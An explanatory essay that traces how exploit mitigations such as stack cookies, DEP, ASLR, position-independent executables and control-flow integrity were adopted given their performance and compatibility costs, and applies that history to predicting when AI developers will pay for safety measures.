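# What the adoption history of exploit mitigations predicts about paying for safety in AI systems

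## Exploit mitigations, AI safety costs and the decision to pay

Exploit mitigations are protections in compilers, operating systems and processors that make software bugs harder to attack without removing them. Most make the protected program run more slowly, use more memory, or stop working with older software. Some mitigations became universal, others stayed optional for years, and people switched a few of them off. Companies that build and sell AI systems now face similar choices, because many measures that make an AI system safer also make it slower, more expensive or less useful. Exploit mitigations have a longer history than AI safety measures, so their adoption is a reasonable basis for predicting when those companies will accept such measures.

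### One bug, and why fixing them all does not work

Suppose a program written in C asks for a user name and sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, to hold it, but the programmer forgot to check the input's length. If someone sends 40 bytes, the program copies all of them, and the last 24 overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. Often that includes the return address, the location from which the processor will continue once the current function finishes. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can replace the return address and send the processor to a different location.

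A buffer overflow is the classic memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such bugs are common in C and C++, which leave memory checks to the programmer. *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert to software makers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" that can corrupt data, expose secrets, crash programs and let attackers run their own code.

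The obvious remedy is to fix the bugs, or to rewrite the software in a language that prevents them. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, their 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences, judged both unrealistic: nobody can find every bug, and there are billions of lines of C and C++ in use. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), had already put the first point into numbers. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours a year finds thousands, but probably not that one. (Anderson put the chance that the defender has it after a year at 10 percent. His own inputs give 1 percent, so the defender's position is worse than he made it.)

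Anderson saw a few ways out of this trap, and one was a single fix for many bugs, such as a new compiler that removes every stack overflow. A mitigation is a weaker version of the same idea. In the example above, the compiler can place a secret value between the buffer and the return address, and have the program stop if that value has changed. The length check is still missing and the 40 bytes still overflow, but the program crashes instead of giving the attacker control. This protects every program rebuilt with that compiler, including programs whose bugs no one has found.

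### What a protection costs, and who pays

Engineers watch running time most closely. They express the slowdown as overhead, the extra time a protected program needs as a percentage of the unprotected program's running time. A job that took 100 seconds and now takes 107 has an overhead of 7 percent. Extra memory and computation count as overhead too. Szekeres and colleagues found that protections with more than roughly 10 percent overhead seldom reach wide use, but some with fairly low overhead also failed, which they attributed to compatibility problems.

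Compatibility cost refers to the existing programs that break or need changing when someone switches on a protection. Programmers may have to edit their source code by hand, which most industry experts regard as impractical, or a protected program may no longer work with an older library that nobody has rebuilt. Protections can also produce false positives, which means they block harmless actions, for example by crashing the program. Mitigations require engineering labour too, because someone has to write them, review them and deal with whatever they break.

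The security researcher Thomas Dullien, who blogs as halvarflake (2020), complained that most mitigations "impose a tax on someone, somewhere", and that their designers often have little experience running the affected systems. Who bears the burden varies. The software's maker spends engineering time. A distributor, such as a Linux project that compiles and ships other people's programs, has to rebuild and test them. The deployer, the business that runs the software, buys more servers. Users wait longer or lose a program they relied on. Third parties tend to be harmed when the protection is absent, for example when thousands of hijacked home computers flood someone's website with traffic.

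Much also depends on the default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses. A protection is opt-in if it is off by default and opt-out if it is on. Whoever sets the default decides for everyone who never opens the settings, but may bear little of the cost or harm.

AI safety measures have the same kinds of costs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models, describes many of them in its account of how developers guard against misuse and loss of control.

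| Kind of cost | Exploit mitigation | AI safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Running time and computation | Extra checks while the program runs | A second model that reads requests and answers, adding delay and computing bills |
| Compatibility | Older libraries that no longer work | Tools, files or networks that an AI agent can no longer reach |
| False positives | A crash in a program that did nothing wrong | A refusal to answer a legitimate medical question |
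| Engineering labour | Writing, reviewing and porting code | Collecting human feedback, retraining monitors for each new model |
| Lost ability | Rare | A model that knows less about pathogens, and so helps less with vaccines |
| Delay | A later release | A staged release that starts with a small group of users |

A safety cost is the compute, capability, convenience, revenue or time that an AI safety measure takes away. The row on lost ability has the weakest counterpart in security, because a mitigation may slow a word processor down but does not make its spell checker less accurate.

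Older writing calls this cost the alignment tax or safety tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divided the tax into worse performance, development expense and the time needed to get a model ready to deploy. He added that companies in a highly competitive market can bear only a small tax. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared, describes a range from no tax to one that eliminates all of the system's usefulness. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that safety work improves the product, in which case a company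 would adopt the measure for commercial reasons alone.

### The private adoption condition

A decision-maker who considers only its own interests pays for a protection when:

(probability of harm) × (loss if it happens) × (share of the loss it bears) × (fraction of the risk removed) > (cost it bears)

This is the private adoption condition. The test for society omits the share and includes everyone's costs, so the two tests can have different results.

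Suppose a company runs a payroll service for other businesses. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that an attacker breaks in through a memory-safety bug and does $10 million of damage. The company would bear $2 million of that, and most of the damage would fall on its clients and their employees. A mitigation would halve the risk and cost the company $50,000 a year in extra servers, with no cost to anyone else. It would avoid 0.02 × $10 million × 0.5 = $100,000 of expected damage a year, twice its price. But the company would save only $20,000 of that, less than it would spend, so it declines the mitigation.

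Making the mitigation more effective would not change the decision, since even a perfect one would save the company only $40,000. The decision would change if a law or contract made the company bear more than half of the loss, if the mitigation cost less than $20,000, or if an incident persuaded managers that the yearly risk was above 5 percent. Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, as described on LessWrong, fit the same inequality. One is to find actors willing to pay the tax, and the other is to do research that reduces it.

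The opposite error can occur when others bear part of the cost. Suppose the maker of the payroll software switches the mitigation on for all its customers. The maker spends a few days on engineering, and the customers buy the servers. The mitigation may then be worthwhile for the maker even if the total cost exceeds the total benefit. halvarflake has roughly this worry, and wants designers to test a mitigation against real bugs before they burden everybody for too little in return.

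Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a related economic model in 2002, which covers a firm's total spending on security, whereas the condition above covers a single measure. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the original model as starting with a probability *v* that an attack on the firm succeeds. Spending *z* lowers that probability to *S(z, v)*, and the firm picks the *z* that maximises the expected loss avoided minus the money spent. For the two families of *S* that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best *z* never exceeds 1/e, about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The payroll company expects to lose $40,000 a year of its own money, so under those assumptions it should never spend more than about $14,700 on this risk. If it bore the whole loss, the ceiling would be about $73,600.

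Users face the same choice when a defence slows their computers. Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan (2022), in *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, tried to put a dollar value on that slowdown. They paid people to let a program cap the processor speed of their own computers, one day at a time, and concluded that users wanted $2.27 a day for a 10 percent slowdown and $4.43 for 30 percent. Over two years that comes to about $1,660 and $3,240. The researchers then considered a hypothetical flaw that lets in ransomware costing the average user $1,000 a year, or $2,000 over two years. A defence that stopped it with 10 percent overhead would be worth having, but one with 30 percent would not. This result depends heavily on the method. When the same researchers slowed people's machines during a short session and asked what they would want for a permanent slowdown, the answers came to $127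 and $823, low enough to make both defences worth having.

### Whose loss it is

Economists of information security have given the share of the loss more attention than any other term. *Security Economics*, Anderson's later history of the field, notes that people often date the field to his 2001 paper. In that paper, Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology, and that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. His leading example was cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed.

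US banks' spending does not fit the condition neatly. They suffered much less fraud than British banks while spending less on security, because they spent the money better. So bearing the loss seems to affect how carefully an organisation chooses its protections as well as how much it pays for them. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore attribute the British result to moral hazard, because bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

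People are least willing to pay to prevent harm to strangers. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, who thought computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop those machines being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Several of the harms that most concern AI developers, such as help with biological weapons, would also fall mainly on people other than the developer and its customers.

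Governments and central banks have since made the same argument. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the Council of Economic Advisers told the White House that firms may rationally underinvest in security because others bear part of the damage. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024) presents a Bank of Canada model in which firms also underinvest, and clients cannot observe what firms spend on protecting them. In that model, a regulator can correct the underinvestment by setting a minimum level of security, or by shifting losses from clients to firms so that firms choose to invest more.

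Nobody knows most of these quantities well. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues pointed out in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) that managers cannot observe the breaches they have prevented, so they have to estimate the savings and then compete for funds against projects that bring in visible revenue. The fraction of risk removed is no easier to estimate. Specialists at a 2017 panel, written up as *Mitigations*, agreed that one recent protection made attacks harder but found it difficult to say how much harder. Because these estimates are so uncertain, one well-publicised attack can reverse a decision even if the actual risk has not changed.

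The condition indicates which facts to collect about a given protection, though it will not predict anyone's choice precisely. The facts are how large the cost was, what broke, who paid, whether the same party stood to lose from an attack, what the default was, who set it, and what event changed the decision. If the event was a new attack, people probably revised their estimate of the risk. If it was a faster processor or a better compiler, the cost probably changed, and if it was a new liability rule, the share of the loss probably did.

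## Stack cookies, non-executable memory and address randomisation

Nearly every desktop computer, server and phone sold today comes with three mitigations against memory-safety bugs: stack cookies, non-executable memory and address randomisation. Each obstructs a different step of the attack on the 16-byte buffer. Stack cookies make it harder to overwrite the return address undetected, address randomisation makes it harder to know which address to put there, and non-executable memory can keep the processor from running the instructions at that address.

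### How they work

A stack cookie, or canary, is the secret value between the buffer and the return address in the earlier example. The program picks a random number when it starts. The compiler adds instructions that copy this number into place when a function begins, compare the copy with the original just before the function returns, and stop the program if they differ. On 64-bit Linux the cookie also contains a zero byte, as Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*. Many of C's text-copying functions stop at a zero byte, so an attacker cannot easily use them to write the correct value back. Cookies do not help if the attacker can write directly to a chosen location beyond the cookie, or can read the program's memory and learn the value.

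How much stack cookies slow a program depends on how many functions the compiler protects. Depuydt and colleagues ran two standard sets of test programs on a recent Intel processor. Cookies in every function slowed the two sets by 2.18 and 3.21 percent. Protecting only the more likely targets, such as functions that hold an array, slowed them by 0.09 and 0.42 percent and caught almost as many overflows.

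Non-executable memory prevents attackers from running code they supply. In the simplest version of the attack, the overlong input contains machine instructions and the new return address points back into the buffer. The processor handles memory in blocks called pages, and the operating system can mark a page as data only. If the processor then tries to run instructions from that page, it raises an error and the program normally ends. The hardware does this check, so the slowdown is negligible. But some harmless programs write new machine code while they run, as web browsers do to speed up JavaScript. These programs have to request executable memory, and many older ones did not.

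Attackers responded by reusing instructions that were already in memory. They can point the return address at an existing library function, or use return-oriented programming, which chains together short fragments of existing code. Either way, they need to know where those instructions are.

Address randomisation (ASLR) makes the location hard to guess by having the operating system load the program's libraries, data and (if the program allows it) main code at random positions. Payer's *Too much PIE is bad for performance* (2012) gives the randomness on 32-bit Linux as 16 bits, or 65,536 possible positions, which is few enough for an attacker to try them all if the target restarts after every crash. A bug that reveals one address can also give away the position of everything loaded alongside it.

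The protections are more effective in combination. Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009) describes non-executable memory, which the company calls Data Execution Prevention (DEP), as generally not robust on its own but very difficult to bypass when combined with address randomisation. The fraction of risk that one mitigation removes therefore depends on which others are on. Szekeres and colleagues nevertheless listed six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against Firefox, Internet Explorer and other programs, that defeated both protections by leaking an address and then reusing existing code.

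Even when a mitigation stops an attack, it may cause a server outage. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) point out that a program which detects an attack this way shuts down, whereas fixing the bug can let it recover and keep running.

### From proposal to default

Stack cookies were the easiest of the three to adopt. Crispin Cowan and colleagues proposed them in 1998, in a modified compiler called StackGuard, and Microsoft added a version to its own compiler in 2002. GCC, the compiler used for most Linux software, did the same in 2005, according to *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022). Distributors could then protect thousands of programs by changing a compiler setting. Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags* describes such a setting, which Ubuntu turns off for a few applications that do not work with it. Szekeres and colleagues attributed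 the popularity of cookies to a slowdown below 1 percent and no compatibility problems.

PaX, a volunteer project that hardened the Linux kernel, released non-executable memory in 2000 and address randomisation in 2001. Ordinary PC processors could not yet mark a page as non-executable, so PaX had to imitate the feature in software, which slowed programs down. AMD added the feature to its processors in 2003 and Intel in 2004. This removed most of the slowdown, but compatibility problems remained on Windows.

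Microsoft introduced DEP to Windows XP with Service Pack 2 in 2004. Microsoft's *Part 3*, a guide to the memory protections in that update, still only hoped that all future processors would support it. Administrators could choose between four settings:

- Opt-in, the default on desktop versions of Windows, protected only programs that someone had marked for it. Microsoft had marked 305.
- Opt-out, the default on servers, protected every program except those that someone had exempted.
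- Always on protected everything, compatible or not.
- Always off protected nothing.

These choices applied to 32-bit programs. For 64-bit programs, DEP was always on and nobody could disable it. That decision was probably much easier because there were few old 64-bit Windows programs to break.

Among the old 32-bit programs, the worst problems came from Microsoft's own Active Template Library, which many developers used to build Windows components. The library generated small pieces of machine code in memory that it had not marked as executable. Raymond Chen's *In Windows XP, even when DEP is on, it's still sometimes off* (2007) recounts that Microsoft's compatibility team concluded that a given computer was almost certain to have at least one incompatible program, so nobody would switch DEP on. Microsoft's workaround was to have Windows recognise the library's instruction sequences, emulate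 them and let the program continue. This kept more computers working but created an exception to the protection.

Browsers constantly handle untrusted material, but Internet Explorer 7 shipped with DEP off because popular add-ons crashed with it on, according to Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part I*. By the time of Internet Explorer 8, in 2009, many add-on makers had released compatible versions. Windows had also added a way for a program to request DEP while keeping the workaround for the old library, and Internet Explorer 8 used this option. Office took longer. Under the always-on setting, Office programs could crash when they opened documents containing macros, and Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 2* (2009) offered a button for customers who wanted to enable DEP for Office themselves. Processors had been able to run DEP with almost no slowdown for five years,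 so speed does not explain the delay.

Windows Vista introduced address randomisation in 2007, but software makers had to mark their programs as compatible, and many did not. In 2009 Microsoft released the Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit, or EMET, a free add-on that let administrators force DEP, address randomisation and other mitigations onto existing programs without the source code. An organisation using EMET had to test each program and exempt those that crashed, but it had a reason to do this work because it would suffer from a break-in. Microsoft planned to end support for EMET in January 2017, then extended it to July 2018. By then it had built most of EMET's functions into Windows 10 as "exploit protection", so no separate download was needed, although the option to force randomisation on unmarked programs stayed off by default.

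### Testing the 10 percent rule

Szekeres and colleagues arrived at their rough limit of 10 percent overhead by comparing designs that had been widely adopted with designs that had not. They noted that some people in the industry wanted less than 5 percent, the view on which Microsoft based the rules of the BlueHat Prize, its contest for new defences. The table shows part of their comparison.

| Design | What it does | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | Compatibility problem | In use in 2013 |
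|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | Blocks code in data pages | 0% | 0% | Programs that generate code | Yes |
| Address randomisation | Moves libraries and data | 0% | 0% | Code must be movable | Yes |
| Stack cookies | Check for overflows before a function returns | 0% | 5% | None | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% | 12% | Error handling | No |
| Full randomisation, 32-bit | Moves the main program too | 10% | 26% | Code must be movable | No |
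| Write Integrity Testing | Restricts which data each instruction can overwrite | 10% | 25% | Unprotected libraries | No |
| Data Space Randomization | Encrypts variables in memory | 15% | 30% | Unprotected libraries | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | Checks that pointers stay within their objects | 60% | 127% | None | No |
| SoftBound | Checks the limits of every pointer at each use | 67% | 150% | Unprotected libraries | No |

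The full comparison covers 14 designs, including early versions of control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program can jump. The four designs in use all had an average slowdown of about zero. Seven others had a slowdown above 10 percent and two were at 10 percent, and none of those nine had been widely adopted. Every case is consistent with the rule, but a limit of 1 percent would fit the evidence better, because no design in use had a slowdown between zero and 10 percent, and the shadow stack, at 5 percent, had not been widely adopted either. The figures are also rough, since most came from each design's own developers, who used different machines and test programs.

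The effects of slowdown and incompatibility are hard to separate in this comparison. Six of the seven designs that slowed programs by more than 10 percent also had trouble with unprotected libraries. The exception, Baggy Bounds, had no listed compatibility problem, so its 60 percent slowdown is the best evidence that slowdown alone can prevent a protection's adoption. Hardware memory tagging later offered a way to check memory accesses with less slowdown. PointGuard, which encrypted every pointer in memory, is the best evidence that incompatibility can also prevent adoption. Szekeres and colleagues blamed its failure mainly on its incompatibility with existing libraries and unmodified source code. PointGuard also had a security weakness, because one leaked pointer could reveal the key to all the others.

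We can learn more from a single protection when either its slowdown or its compatibility problems changed while the other stayed about the same. DEP's slowdown was negligible from the start on suitable processors, and Microsoft extended the protection as compatibility improved. Position-independent programs on Linux are closer to the reverse case, where the slowdown changed and compatibility stayed about the same.

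### Position-independent programs

For years, address randomisation on Linux moved libraries but usually left the main program at a fixed address, so attackers could reuse its code without guessing. To randomise the main program's address too, a distributor has to compile each program as a position-independent executable (PIE), which runs correctly wherever the system loads it.

Payer compiled 19 test programs with and without position independence for 32-bit x86 processors, then standard in PCs. The average slowdown was 10 percent. A test of the Perl language took 463 seconds instead of 369, about 25 percent more, whereas one simulation program took 328 seconds instead of 327. The slowdown depended on how heavily a program used registers, the few slots inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. These processors had eight registers, of which a program could use six or seven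 for its own values. Position independence took up one of those to keep track of where the program was in memory, so programs that worked with many values at once had to fetch them from memory repeatedly.

Ubuntu compiled only a few security-critical programs this way. Payer counted 27 in the October 2011 release. This limited the overhead to the programs where harm was most likely, but every other program kept its fixed address.

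The 64-bit successors to these processors have twice as many registers and can address memory by its distance from the current instruction, so position independence no longer ties up a register. In a quick test on such a system, Payer found an average slowdown of 3.6 percent. The distributions did not react at once, and in a 2014 discussion on oss-sec, a mailing list for open-source security, participants were still asking Linux vendors whether the 64-bit slowdown was large enough to justify leaving the protection off.

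Fedora, another large Linux distribution, took up the matter in January 2015. In *F22 System Wide Change*, the Red Hat engineer Jelinek (2015) put the 32-bit overhead at 10 to 30 percent. On a 64-bit machine, he found that building GCC took 2.1 percent more processor time with a position-independent copy of its C++ compiler. Fedora's steering committee first rejected the change for Fedora 22 by seven votes to none, according to jreznik's 2015 ticket *F23 System Wide Change*. A participant in the ticket explained that package maintainers would have too little time before the release to repair whatever failed to build if Fedora recompiled everything, and that computing time was not the obstacle. The committee later approved the change for Fedora 23.

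Until then, each maintainer had to opt in by adding a line to a package's build instructions (Kurik 2015, *Harden All Packages*). The new default caused problems in a good deal of old code. Fedora's list of regressions includes hand-written assembly code that somebody had to convert, and programs such as Emacs that had to switch address randomisation off. Fedora also turned on a related protection that makes a program look up all its library functions when it starts. One developer reported that this had lengthened a package's build from about two and a half minutes to three and a half, and that video drivers failed to load. He wanted to limit the protection to main programs. Another participant preferred to keep it on and leave the maintainers of the unusual packages and the slow build script to work around it, so the dispute was as much about who should do the extra work as about how much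 of a burden the protection was.

The new default also missed many programs. A follow-up count on a Fedora mailing list found that 5,166 of 16,615 programs, or 31 percent, were still not position-independent, including the virus scanner ClamAV and the network tool Wireshark. Their maintainers had not obviously chosen to opt out, and the poster concluded that the new build settings were not reaching them.

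Ubuntu switched on position independence for its main 64-bit versions in October 2016. The change broke the Linux kernel's build, and Beattie (2016), in *disable -pie when gcc has it enabled by default*, proposed exempting the kernel. He also wrote that there was no plan to enable the setting for 32-bit PCs. Ubuntu enabled it for them a year later because it judged the security benefit large enough, although it still estimates the slowdown on those machines at 5 to 10 percent.

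So the fall in overhead did matter, but it took years to have an effect. AMD had sold 64-bit PC processors since 2003, Payer published his measurement in 2012, and the defaults changed in 2015 and 2016. Ubuntu's 32-bit decision also shows that distributors will sometimes accept overhead near the limit. Few users were still affected by then, since Ubuntu stopped producing 32-bit desktop installers with the same release, and maintaining a separate default for a shrinking group is a nuisance.

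### Cheap protections that device makers skip

Stack cookies are not used everywhere, despite their low overhead and good compatibility. Yu and colleagues looked for them in routers, cameras, storage boxes and other devices that run Linux. They downloaded 18,020 firmware images, the software packages that run a device, from 38 suppliers. They managed to unpack 10,685, which contained about 3 million program and library files.

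Stack cookies protected 29.7 percent of those files, compared with 85.3 percent in Debian, a Linux distribution for ordinary computers. Most of the protected files came from two makers of storage devices, QNAP and Synology, and without them the share was 3.28 percent. The router maker AVM used cookies in 81.5 percent of its files, Netgear in 2.2 percent, and 11 suppliers in none. Because suppliers differed this much, technical limits probably don't explain the gap with Debian.

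Device makers rarely added stack cookies when they updated their firmware. Yu and colleagues followed about 279,000 files through successive versions of the same firmware and found that suppliers had added stack cookies to 438, removed them from 284, and changed nothing in the rest. Non-executable memory did spread, from almost no programs before 2010 to nearly all in the latest images. The researchers credited newer versions of the Linux kernel, including a 2016 fix for MIPS processors, on which Linux had been running some of its own code from the stack. Device makers got that protection when they upgraded, without having to decide on it separately.

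The private adoption condition may explain the missing cookies. If criminals take over a router, the loss falls on its owner and on whoever they attack next. The manufacturer bears so little of it that even a very cheap protection may not be worth adding, and buyers cannot see which compiler settings it used. Other results are consistent with this explanation. The researchers identified 1,360 files with a known memory-safety bug on 369 devices, and only 3.5 percent of those files had stack cookies. Routers, which face the internet, had fewer cookies than devices with less network exposure.

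But the study does not establish the motive, because the researchers chose not to contact the manufacturers. They proposed more mundane causes. Suppliers often build firmware with a tool called Buildroot, which did not fully support stack cookies until 2013, and the version they used was five years old on average. They also copied finished files from product to product, and even from each other, so only 8.9 percent of the files were unique. Debian's volunteers do not bear the losses from their users' break-ins either, yet they protect most of their software. They rebuild it regularly with up-to-date tools, so they get better compiler defaults with little extra effort.

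The protection may also slow small devices more. Yu and colleagues measured a 6.6 percent slowdown from stack cookies on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, and 10.9 percent from five mitigations together. In 2024, Depuydt and colleagues measured only 0.09 to 0.42 percent for selective cookies on an Intel processor, but they did not count how many devices use the protection. The firmware in the 2022 study goes up to 2021, so its adoption figures predate the strongest legal pressure so far.

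That pressure comes from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation covering most hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must supply products with a secure default configuration and use appropriate exploit mitigations to reduce the impact of an incident. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and their other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaching the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

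The risk of a fine gives a manufacturer a financial reason to add mitigations even if it never pays for a customer's break-in. Suppose a router maker spends €100,000 a year rebuilding its firmware with current mitigations, and the highest possible fine is €15 million. The work pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that fine by more than about 0.67 percentage points. The incentive could be weaker in practice because regulators may impose smaller fines or none.

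The Act requires security appropriate to the product's risks, but it does not name stack cookies or set an acceptable slowdown. Most manufacturers will also assess their own products, so a company could still argue that a 10.9 percent slowdown is too much for a small processor. Using a ten-year-old build tool would be harder to defend. The design rules mostly don't apply to devices on the market before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so many unprotected routers will remain in use for years.

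## Control-flow integrity

Stack cookies, non-executable memory and address randomisation still let an attacker leak an address and reuse code already in memory. Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts this reuse by stopping the program when it is about to jump to a destination that its source code does not allow. Researchers proposed CFI in 2005, and within about a decade compilers could apply it with an average slowdown of a few percent, below the roughly 10 percent that usually prevents wide adoption. Nearly two decades after the proposal, most programs on Android phones and almost all programs on Linux PCs still lacked it.

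### Calls and returns

Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination, which attackers cannot change because the program's code is in read-only memory. The vulnerable jumps read their destination from writable memory while the program runs. For example, a music player might store the address of the function that decodes the current file, because MP3 and FLAC files need different functions. An attacker who overwrites that address through a memory-safety bug can make the player call a library function that runs system commands.

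To prevent this, the compiler lists the functions that the call could legitimately reach and inserts a check just before the call. No compiler can work out exactly where every such call may go, so the lists include some functions that the call never uses. Clang, the C and C++ compiler of the LLVM project, allows any function of the same type, meaning the same kinds of inputs and output. If the decoders take a file name and return a number, an attacker could still redirect the call to a function that deletes a named file and returns a number, but not to one that takes two file names.

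Clang's policy is fairly precise. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard is coarser, using a single list for the whole program and allowing a call to any function the compiler has marked as a possible target, whatever the function's type. The check is a quick table lookup, and it seldom breaks old code because it ignores type mismatches. But it leaves attackers many more functions to choose from. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) considered a C library with 1.8 megabytes of code. A policy that rules out 99.9 percent of the possible destinations still leaves 1,841, which they thought was probably enough for any attack. Precise policies have limits too, since researchers have built attacks that use only permitted jumps.

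Returns are easier to check precisely because a finished function should go back to only one place, the one that called it. A shadow stack keeps a second copy of each return address in separate memory, and the program stops if the two copies differ. Software versions had a flaw on PC processors. These processors write the return address to ordinary memory before the program can copy it, so an attacker may be able to change it in between. LLVM's developers removed their PC version for this reason. *On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) reports that Microsoft tested a software shadow stack called Return Flow Guard and found a similar flaw.

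Newer processors do this in hardware. Intel's chips since the 11th generation and AMD's since Zen 3 write both copies of the return address as part of the call instruction, and keep the second in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. Most existing programs do not need to be recompiled. Recent Arm processors, the kind used in phones, can instead add a cryptographic signature to the return address and verify it before use.

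### How the overhead fell

The 2005 design, by Martín Abadi and colleagues, slowed their test programs by 16 percent on average. For almost ten years, nobody produced a version suitable for wide adoption. In 2014, Caroline Tice and colleagues added call checks to GCC and LLVM, and Microsoft released Control Flow Guard. Android adopted Clang's version for some components in version 8.1, at the end of 2017. Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, uses Clang's version for calls through function pointers and for C++ virtual calls, where an object's type determines which function runs.

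By 2016 there were enough working versions of control-flow integrity for Burow and colleagues to run several on the same machine, comparing each with the compiler it was built on.

| Design | What it checks | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original design (2005, older tests) | Calls and returns | 16% |
| LLVM 3.7 | C++ virtual calls only | 1.1% |
| Control Flow Guard | Calls, coarsely | 2.3% |
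| LLVM 3.9 | Virtual calls and function pointers, precisely | 4.4% |
| πCFI, a research design, at its stricter setting | Calls and returns, precisely | 5.8% |

More precise checks and wider coverage slowed programs more, but all the average slowdowns in 2016 were below 6 percent. Burow and colleagues concluded that speed was no longer a good reason to reject CFI. Some programs slowed down more than the average. One that processes XML, a text format for structured data, ran 7.2 percent slower with LLVM 3.9 and 17.6 percent slower with the stricter πCFI.

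The compatibility problems in the same experiment were more serious. About a quarter of the test suite's 19 C and C++ programs failed or needed changes, even though they are standard and well maintained. With LLVM 3.9, the researchers could not build and run two of them, and they had to patch three others that broke the rules in harmless ways.

Newer measurements of slowdown vary widely between protections. Depuydt and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.99 and 0.40 percent from hardware shadow stacks on their two sets of test programs, less than they measured for stack cookies in every function. Houy and Bartel (2024) added Clang's checks by hand to the Java Virtual Machine, the program that runs Java software, which slowed it by about 11.5 percent on average (*Lessons Learned and Challenges of Deploying Control Flow Integrity in Complex Software*). Overhead can therefore still be an obstacle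 for an individual large program, even though it is low for most.

### Who switched it on

Sabine Houy and Alexandre Bartel of Umeå University also carried out the broadest count of CFI in use, *Twenty years later*. It covers 102 system images, half Android and half Ubuntu or Debian, with about 610,000 program and library files. Compilers do not label files that have CFI, so Houy and Bartel wrote a tool that searches the machine code for the checks.

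On Google's Android phones, the share of C and C++ files with call checks rose from about 7 percent in Android 10 (2019) to 20.1 percent in Android 11, 26.8 percent in Android 12 and 28.7 percent in Android 13 (2022). In 2022 the share was 0.22 percent in Debian and 0.08 percent in Ubuntu, with no upward trend, and the true Linux figures could be close to zero. When Houy and Bartel ran their tool on 80,770 Linux files that predate Clang's CFI feature, it wrongly reported CFI in 110 of them (0.14 percent), all Linux kernel modules. The 2022 detection rates are similar, and those detections also come mostly from the kernel.

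Much of the growth in Android coverage in the survey probably came from the kernel. Becker, Hollick and Classen examined 33 Android images and counted programs, libraries and kernel modules separately. On Google's Pixel 7, Clang's checks covered 7 percent of programs, 17 percent of libraries and all 241 kernel modules. The combined figure of 29 percent matches the survey, but more than half of the protected files were kernel modules. In Google's generic Android images, which have no kernel modules, coverage of programs rose from 5 percent in Android 10 to 9 percent in Android 14, while coverage of libraries fell from 9 to 8 percent.

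Return-address protection spread faster. In the generic images, signed return addresses went from no files in Android 11 to 39 percent of programs and 22 percent of libraries in Android 14. The blog post *Paper Notes* (2025) criticises Houy and Bartel for counting only Clang's scheme and missing Arm's hardware protections. The criticism is fair if 28.7 percent is taken as the share of Android with any form of CFI, but it does not affect the comparison of Clang's checks on Android and Linux.

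Windows is much further along. In a preview build of Windows 11, Becker and colleagues found that only 2.63 percent of files had no call checks. About 86 percent had eXtended Flow Guard, which was then available only in preview builds. This more precise successor to Control Flow Guard compares function types, as Clang does. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*, Microsoft had started work on it by 2019, a year after removing Control Flow Guard from its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. eXtended Flow Guard can still allow a call that fails the type check if the destination has only the older protection, so Microsoft can convert files gradually without breaking the rest.

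How much of the system each company controls explains a good part of these differences. Microsoft makes both the compiler and the operating system, and can rebuild its own files and fix whatever breaks. Apple has even more control because it also designs the chips. Google controls Android's build system, and its engineers extended and patched Clang's version of control-flow integrity so that programs would stop crashing. They also accepted slower builds, because Clang has to analyse a whole program at once, which takes more memory and processor time.

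Ubuntu and Debian have no equivalent. They build mostly with GCC, whose call checks are available only after someone rebuilds GCC with an extra option. Clang's checks are largely left to each application's developers, and Ubuntu and Debian contain on average more than five times as many C and C++ files as Android. The same distributions readily adopt protections that need only a compiler setting. By 2023, Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch Linux were compiling programs to support Intel's hardware protections, including the shadow stack. But according to Depuydt and colleagues, in late 2024 the shadow stack still took effect only if someone opted in through a setting in the system's C library.

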